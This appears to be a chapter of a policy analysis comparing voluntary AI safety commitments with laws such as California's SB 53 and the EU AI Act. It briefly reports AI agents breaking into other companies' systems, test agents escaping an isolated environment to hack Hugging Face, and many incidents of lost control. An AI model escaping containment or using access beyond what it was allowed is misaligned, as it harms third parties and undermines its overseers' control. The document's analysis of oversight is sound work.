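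*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses public documents to assess whether companies have kept their eight promises. It breaks the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using excerpts from the commitments. The promise about model weights, for instance, becomes three indicators: whether the company describes its security practices for weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it.

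The researchers then scored all 16 companies on each indicator, making 480 decisions. A company scored one point if its own published material showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. They searched by hand and used an AI search tool to find more documents. They didn't count leaks, press reports or other people's analyses, and they stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

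The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent), and Apple lowest, with four (13 percent). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off and OpenAI 17 months before, which explains part of the gap.

Companies scored an average of only 17 percent on model weight security. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored nothing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together earned eight of the 48 points available to all the companies. The low scores are worrying because stolen weights can't be recalled, and a thief could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. But some of the 11 companies mostly don't develop their own models, so a promise to protect unreleased weights was a poor fit for them. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to particular kinds of company.

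The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each scored at least 60 percent. Membership may have encouraged good practice, but these are also rich companies with large safety and communications teams. One indicator was whether a company took part in a forum for sharing information, so members probably earned a point or two just by belonging.

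### Why 53 percent is not a compliance rate

This average depends on what companies chose to publish, whereas NIH counted the papers researchers had actually deposited when it reported collecting 19 percent under its voluntary policy. We therefore can't conclude from the two figures that AI companies keep their promises better than biologists do.

That can make a company look worse than it is. Only the sixth promise required public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven and say nothing about them. A developer might not want thieves to know how it guards its weights, for example. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate evidence that a company kept a promise, not that they found a breach. They argue that companies could nearly always disclose a little more without giving up anything important. That seems right, since a company can confirm that it has an insider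 threat programme without explaining how to evade it.

The method can also give a company too high a score. The researchers relied on each company's account of itself and had no way to inspect its work, so a company could earn a point for a well-written policy even if its staff ignored it. Some indicators were also very easy to satisfy. One was whether the company "advances AI safety research", which almost any large developer would satisfy.

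The scores also can't show that signing changed anything. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would do such testing. It deserves credit for the testing, but the promise can't have caused it. The University of Kansas likewise already had an open access policy when it signed the Berlin Declaration. To find an effect of signing, a researcher would need to compare what each company did before and after it signed, and what similar companies did without signing. Wang and colleagues don't make these comparisons. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can see what the companies changed.

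The study's more secure finding is that, for some of the promises, researchers with a detailed rubric and hundreds of documents still couldn't establish whether most of the companies had kept them, seventeen months after the first companies signed.

### Seoul and the promise to publish a framework

The commitments that 16 organisations made at Seoul in May 2024 improved on this in one respect. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, so anyone could check whether it had done so.

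The signatories also made a more substantial promise than any in the 2023 list. They said they would set thresholds for the level of risk they would consider intolerable unless they could reduce it, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The group was also broader, with Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China alongside the American companies.

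Some, but not all, of the companies published frameworks. By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, companies had published or announced at least a dozen. Companies outside the original 16, such as Nvidia and Magic, have also written frameworks, so this total doesn't show that 12 of the 16 kept the promise.

A company can publish a safety framework that falls well short of good risk management. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent, and a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Few frameworks stated in numbers how much risk the company would accept, and they generally did not specify which capabilities would make it pause development.

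Those are demanding standards for a young field, and a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. Nuclear operators have decades of data on how often pumps fail, but nobody has comparable data on AI models. Even so, vague thresholds weaken the central Seoul promise. The signatories set the thresholds themselves, and if a developer hasn't said which risks are intolerable, it is hard to show that it has exceeded its threshold.

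### One accord with two names

The commitment that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 has gone by two names. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI published on Webindia123, gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and he told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" on the day of the signing.

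The voluntary safety pact and the Joint Commitment are the same document. Both accounts describe a text released on 29 September and signed by the same six companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a promise that AI tools will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" from the copy Trump posted on his social media platform. The same phrase appears in ANI's account of the Joint Commitment.

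Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023 and at Seoul, did not sign. The companies made the promise about hacking because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the White House was under pressure to respond before the November elections.

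### The four layers

The accord describes "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the wording.

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during both training and deployment. ("Alignment" here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends.) The controls cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and should also stop models from breaking into systems.
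2. **An internal team.** A group within the company makes sure that the controls are "operating as intended" and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor.** The company partners with an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same thing from outside.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and oversees the repairs.

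Suppose a developer is training a model that turns out to be good at finding flaws in banking software. The developer's monitoring, the first layer, should detect this. The internal team would check that the monitoring had worked, the outside auditor would check again, and the directors would hear about any failure. Big companies handle their accounts in much the same way, and this has advantages over asking engineers to check their own work. It also covers training, when the developer might otherwise be the only one who knows what a model can do.

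But the auditor checks whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer could design weak controls, run them flawlessly and receive a clean report. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, so in this respect the accord requires less than the Seoul commitments did. The layers also don't include publication of the auditor's findings, which go to the board. The public may never see them, although the accord's stated purpose includes giving the public confidence in the technology. And unlike a funder checking a grant report, the auditor is hired by the company it checks.

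The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. This could strengthen the controls over time, but the same companies would decide on any changes.

### "Should", "must" and "morally binding"

Under the accord, companies "should implement" the four layers. News reports made this sound firmer. ANI wrote that the document "mandates" the layers and that companies "must" carry them out, but both words are the agency's own. The accord comes closer to a promise in its closing lines, where the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires these steps.

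The accord is more concrete than the Berlin Declaration because it concerns the companies' own staff, auditors and directors. In a year, an outsider will be able to check whether Nvidia has an auditor.

The accord sets no penalty. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen from developers. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but they would be catching people who do harm with a model, not checking whether developers keep their word.

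Trump's phrase "morally binding" makes some sense, because a chief executive who signs in front of the president and the press will find it embarrassing to back out and may also feel an obligation. Trump also called the accord "almost like a constitution, in a way", which is harder to defend because constitutions are normally backed by courts. He said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members.

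Embarrassment works best as a way to enforce promises when someone is willing to publicize breaches. The government would be the natural candidate, since it is the other party to the accord, but it has political ties to the industry. The Straits Times notes that Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Such donations make it unwise to assume that the White House would complain about a breach, though they don't show that it would overlook one.

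Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and the signatories said that codifying the accord in law "may make sense" over time, which commits nobody to supporting a bill. Observers disagree about how long the voluntary stage should last. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers a path to self-regulation in many ways a positive step but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in the month of the signing, warns that treating such arrangements as permanent would lead to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

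Outsiders can at least read the accord, unlike the voluntary framework that followed June's executive order. The administration reportedly declined to publish that framework, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, so outsiders could not score companies against it.

### The deadlines of December 2026

A White House task force took charge of following up the accord. Gold (2026) reported in mid-October, in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, that the task force had formally adopted its charter. On 3 December its leaders met the companies and agreed on the dates the accord had lacked. Stan (2026) gives those dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, drawing on a White House statement published that evening.

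| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for building technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal standards that set a minimum for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent directors, as a board committee, to check compliance |

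The list of companies has SpaceX where the September reports had xAI, another of Musk's companies.

These dates make the accord easier to check than the Berlin Declaration was. By New Year's Day, journalists will be able to ask six companies for the name of their auditor. Companies have to announce the roadmap, so its absence would be obvious.

It is much less clear what happens after the auditors are hired. Stan points out that they have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and meet its deadline even if the first assessment took two years. The published deadlines also do not specify who counts as independent, whether the auditor will see models before their release, or what happens after a bad report.

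The auditors are also due to start a month before the minimum standards have to exist, so at first they may have little to audit against. That could be useful if companies ask the auditors to help shape the standards, although an auditor who helped write a standard is less independent when judging it. The standards are "internal", which suggests six different sets, so a company that fails its own strict standard might look worse than a company that passes a lax one.

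The wording gets weaker towards the end of the list. Companies are to hire an auditor, but they only "aim" to hold the board meeting. This may be ordinary caution, because directors are busy and January leaves little time, but it means a company could miss the last deadline without breaking its commitment.

Press accounts disagree about whether the dates are binding. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls them "binding", citing a report by the news site Semafor. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a passage from that report that describes "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord". "Official" is more accurate, because the companies agreed to the dates and the government published them, but attaching a date to a voluntary promise doesn't make it a legal duty. LaCasse adds that nobody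 knows what consequences, if any, would follow from missing a deadline.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In the same week, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories of a different kind of text in Britain, a set of ten principles. King Charles had invited people from the industry and elsewhere to Dumfries House in Scotland two months before, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the principles from their discussions.

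Under the principles, developers should build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", and humans should stay in control of them. Other principles concern prudence, fairness, human dignity and environmental protection. LaCasse reports that it was unclear at the signing whether the principles were binding on anyone.

Of the four texts, this one is closest to the Berlin Declaration. It states a shared aim in terms that a wide range of organisations could accept, and no reports mention a deadline or a check. Reaching agreement apparently took some work, since the king referred to "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". Microsoft signed the principles but not the White House accord, so it chose the text with fewer commitments that anyone could verify, though one can't infer much from a single case.

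### How a developer can take a promise back

A company can weaken a voluntary commitment without breaking it, because it can usually rewrite the terms. For example, the Seoul promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks depends on thresholds that each company sets in its own framework. A company that edits its framework can therefore change what it has promised without any change to the Seoul text.

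Anthropic is the best-known example. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, one of the first safety frameworks, centered on a commitment to pause. If the company's models became dangerous faster than it could build the required safeguards, it would stop training more capable ones until the safeguards caught up. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not.

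Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in *Time* magazine, saying that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argued that when a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to study the most capable models. In the new policy, Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised to disclose more, including regular reports on the risks of its models.

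Critics thought Anthropic had given up the part of its commitment that mattered. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, worried that without fixed thresholds danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. The statement also accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

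The argument from competition is serious. If five other developers carried on, a pause by a sixth might barely delay the dangerous technology. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is tested only when a developer has something to lose by pausing. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would lead other companies to make similar promises. Several published frameworks but did not join it in a firm commitment to stop, and Anthropic now considered it pointless to keep its promise alone.

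Anthropic's position since then has been fairly consistent. According to Duball, by September 2026 no one was calling more loudly than Amodei for developers to slow down together. Someone can sensibly favour a limit on every company and refuse one that applies only to their own. Outsiders who had relied on the 2023 commitment were still worse off, and they had no say in the change. NIH's director would need an act of Congress to make deposit voluntary again, whereas Anthropic could remove its commitment by publishing a new version of its policy.

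## Which AI promises have become law

In January 2026 a California law took effect that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic, for example, can still rewrite its framework but must now have one. The law turns a promise from the Seoul summit into a legal duty, and it is the closest thing in AI so far to an open access mandate. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union imposes much the same duty by different means. Regulators are also testing whether they can use older consumer protection laws to hold developers to what they tell the public.

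### From Seoul to California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. But not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so the legislature concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. NIH had reasoned the same way about depositing papers, but it had measured compliance, whereas the legislature gave no figure.

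A large developer must now "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The law requires the framework to cover ten subjects but doesn't prescribe what the developer must do about each. The subjects include how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the risk, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights.

The words "comply with" make a developer's own framework binding under California law. If the framework says that outside biologists will test each new model before release, a developer that skips those tests breaks state law, even though no California statute mentions them. Under the Seoul commitments alone, the developer would have risked only criticism.

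The law leaves out the boldest Seoul promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model if its risks stayed above the developer's own threshold. SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds but not to stop at them. An early version of New York's law would have banned the release of high-risk models, but CSIS reports that legislators removed the ban. Anthropic acted consistently with the Seoul text when it withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, but CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled it to do so.

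If a developer put a promise to stop in its own framework, SB 53 would require it to keep that promise until it published a new version. The law allows a developer to change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause in February 2026, and it required Anthropic to explain the change publicly but did not prevent it.

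The law has several other requirements for large developers:

- With each new model, they publish a report summarising their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.
- They report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens someone's life.
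- They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their framework, although a reasonable statement in good faith is exempt.
- They may not punish employees responsible for managing these risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

A company counts as a large developer if it has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above the computing threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because developers rarely publish how many operations they use in training.

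The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A company that passes the first test but earns less than $500 million still has to report incidents and publish a shorter report on each model. However, the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so the smaller company apparently faces no fine for ignoring these duties.

### The first tests of the law

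The first public accusation came within six weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model that OpenAI had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

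OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that this model couldn't. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

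Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The dispute also shows a weakness in holding companies to their own safety frameworks. Breaches of a precise framework are easier to catch, so lawyers will tend to recommend vague ones.

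In a more serious event in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider this a reportable incident. The law's definitions help explain why. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

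State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener now says the governor should have signed it. OpenAI also wanted a stronger law after the hack. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company had opposed the original.

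Meanwhile, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation, and he served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued on 16 November. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, one against unfair and fraudulent business practices and one against public nuisances, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control, while it missed signs that agents had escaped and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

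Bonta may have had practical reasons for relying on the older laws. Neither requires a near-catastrophe, and both let him ask a court to change how OpenAI works and to take away profits, whereas SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a fine. The fines under the older laws are much smaller, though, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The article also reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

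OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled yet. By early December 2026 there were no reports of a fine under SB 53 itself.

Fines may be the wrong way to judge SB 53 if *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is right about the law's purpose. The report, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the law as a way to collect evidence. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. So the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose how these work, and checks the disclosures.

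According to a Carnegie analysis, decisions in the law's first years will shape California's approach for a long time. The state must decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. By January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

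So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. Officials can read what companies send, but SB 53 gives them no right to examine a model, and it would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Contributors to the Carnegie report now work for both the state and AI companies, with one author at California's Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group at OpenAI.

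### New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, finds that all three states' laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. His endorsement is notable because the institute is a conservative think tank, and many critics of state AI laws are on the political right.

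The laws differ mainly in how quickly developers must report an incident and in whether anyone outside the company checks its conduct.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
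| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Required every year from January 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, from January 2027 |

The start dates for Illinois come from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and most of the other comparisons come from CSIS.

Audits were the hardest provision to pass. In July 2025, California's legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators dropped their audit requirement after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its requirement despite fierce lobbying by technology companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI, and became the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway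 and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Under the Illinois law, an auditor will check whether a company has followed its own framework. This closes one gap in the California law, which relies on whistleblowers, watchdog groups and the company's own reports to reveal a breach. But a developer that sets itself low standards can still pass, as under the White House accord. Illinois also imposes duties on the auditors, who can face penalties. CSIS worries that this could deter the small research groups that do most of this work.

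### The European code that companies may decline to sign

The EU uses a voluntary text together with a binding one. The binding text, the 2024 AI Act, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the EU's AI Office can also designate less powerful models as subject to them.

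The Act words these duties broadly. A separate Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models describes how a company could meet them, including by adopting a safety framework. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

A company that declines to sign the White House accord has promised nothing, but one that refuses to sign the European code must still comply with the law and only loses one convenient way of doing so. The code can therefore require more than most voluntary texts. For example, it requires outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts.

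Companies have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the powers that began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to correct problems, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

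The AI Office began with formal requests for information, sending the first on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received requests, covering safety, security and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer writing in December, is the better source for the date. No fine had been reported by then.

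The EU has far stronger powers on paper than California, but it is unclear whether it has the capacity to use them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

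### When a safety promise is also a sales claim

A developer can be liable for a broken promise even where no AI law applies. Consumer protection laws generally forbid businesses to mislead their customers, and a statement about safety can mislead as easily as one about price. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A company tells the public something definite, for instance that it monitors every test of its models.
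2. The statement is likely to affect a reasonable customer's decision to use or pay for the product.
3. The statement is false, or the company keeps repeating it after it has stopped being true.

The regulator can punish the company for deceiving people without showing that the promise was binding or that the company had any duty to monitor its tests.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal version of this rule. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had confirmed it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible consumer protection violations. The agency had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs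 testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models. A subpoena is a demand for information, so none of this shows that either company broke the law.

States have similar powers, and California's suit against OpenAI and an earlier one by Florida both rely partly on them. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks while aggressively marketing ChatGPT, including to children.

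This route could give the White House accord some legal force that its text lacks. If a company announces in January that an independent auditor is checking its safety controls when none is, the FTC would have a specific false claim to act on. It could do much less with a statement that a company "aims" to develop AI responsibly.

A company can also protect itself from deception law by saying less. If a developer deletes its safety page, a regulator has no claims to test. Large developers in California no longer have that option, because SB 53 requires them to publish a framework. The two kinds of law therefore work better together.

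### Attempts in Congress

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act. CSIS finds that the draft's section on frontier models has the same main elements as the state laws. The draft would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A federal law could therefore extend the California model to the whole country, or replace it with something weaker if the final text dropped the frontier section but kept the suspension.

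Senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz proposed a tougher approach on 24 September, in a bill that Mills, writing for a small AI news site, calls the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Opponents blocked the bill five days later, the same day six companies signed the White House accord. The timing suggests a choice between the two approaches, but it doesn't show that the accord caused the bill to fail.

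Some of the demand for federal rules comes from within the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed in July by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers were self-selected, but they wanted government action rather than another promise from their employers.

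In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block a risky training run. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan would go well beyond SB 53, because the government could block a training run even if the developer had followed its own framework.

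### Objections to writing promises into law

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry getting rules that serve its own interests. Large companies can more easily afford lawyers and auditors and withstand a three-month wait than a new competitor can, so they may gain from rules that seem burdensome. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that early AI regulation in general may entrench the companies best able to comply, which would then have less reason to pursue disruptive technology.

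SB 53 fits the charge poorly, although the charge deserves an answer because a company would naturally propose rules it can live with. A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. OpenAI opposed the bill. The revenue test also exempts start-ups from having to write a framework. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened the law. Such lobbying also helps established companies by keeping the rules close to what they already do.

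Amodei's proposal is harder to defend on this point, because blocked training runs and waiting periods could hold back a challenger. But much would depend on which companies the rules covered. A waiting period for only the strongest models would mostly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic.

Another objection is that one state's rules would affect a product that people use everywhere. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation observes that a farmer can build different pig pens for California, but a developer can't afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. The R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* adds that such rules rest on "amorphous safety concerns" and could hold American companies back in their race with China.

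That is a good argument against 50 sets of rules about how to train a model, but the laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require documents, reports and audits, and a developer can write one framework that satisfies all three. Conflicts could still grow, because state legislatures have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills on all subjects and enacted 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The centre thinks the three frontier laws look intentionally coordinated, however.

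An advantage of self-regulation, which Londono of the Cato Institute welcomed in the White House accord, is that companies can revise a standard in weeks. California would need its legislature to correct its narrow definition of an incident, which left out the Hugging Face attack. But self-regulation had not prevented that attack, and OpenAI responded by asking for a stronger law. Companies can also weaken a standard quickly, as Anthropic showed when it removed its commitment to pause.

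### Did the promises lead to the laws?

SB 53 closely resembles the Seoul commitments, and the law's findings partly support the view that it grew out of them, since the legislature described the voluntary frameworks and then made them compulsory. CSIS also finds that bills close to industry practice have passed while stricter ones failed. Without the frameworks, legislators would have had to invent a set of duties and persuade a reluctant governor that companies could meet them.

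The push for a law, however, came from elsewhere. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and the legislature passed it. Newsom vetoed the bill, then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and is much narrower than SB 1047. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the senator's own announcement, also credits the experts. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order.

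CSIS describes the process as "coevolution". The same few companies, academics and advocacy groups advised governments on several texts at once, so ideas moved back and forth between the texts. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU code. Laws may also have shaped promises. Illinois required independent audits in July 2026, and the White House accord included a promise of them in September, but the order of events is again only weak evidence of influence.

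The voluntary texts therefore gave legislators both vocabulary and a working model that they could easily make compulsory. California cited uneven reporting under that model as its reason to act, but it would very likely have legislated without the Seoul commitments, since it had already tried to. The promises mostly influenced what the law contains, including how little it demands. Developers must follow the frameworks they write, but they may still decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to release.

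## Enforcement features that AI developers do not face

The fourth premise of the argument from open access is that AI commitments have counterparts to the features that made funder mandates work, or that someone could supply them. The voluntary commitments lack most of these features, and the new laws supply only some of them, usually in part. A biomedical researcher who took NIH money in 2008 did not write the deposit rule, could not change it, and would need NIH again when the grant ran out. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI write the safety frameworks that California requires them to follow, and their money comes from customers and investors.

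| Feature | Open access mandates | Voluntary AI commitments | New AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the promise | Funders bind the people they pay | Developers restrain themselves | Governments bind developers, but US states let them write their own frameworks |
| Dependence | Researchers need the next grant | Developers need nothing comparable from whoever receives the promise | No grant to lose, though the EU can restrict access to its market |
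| Observability | Anyone can search a repository | Outsiders see what companies publish | More documents, some of them redacted or confidential |
| Independence of the checker | The funder checks | The company hires the auditor | Illinois will require independent audits from 2028; EU officials can test models |
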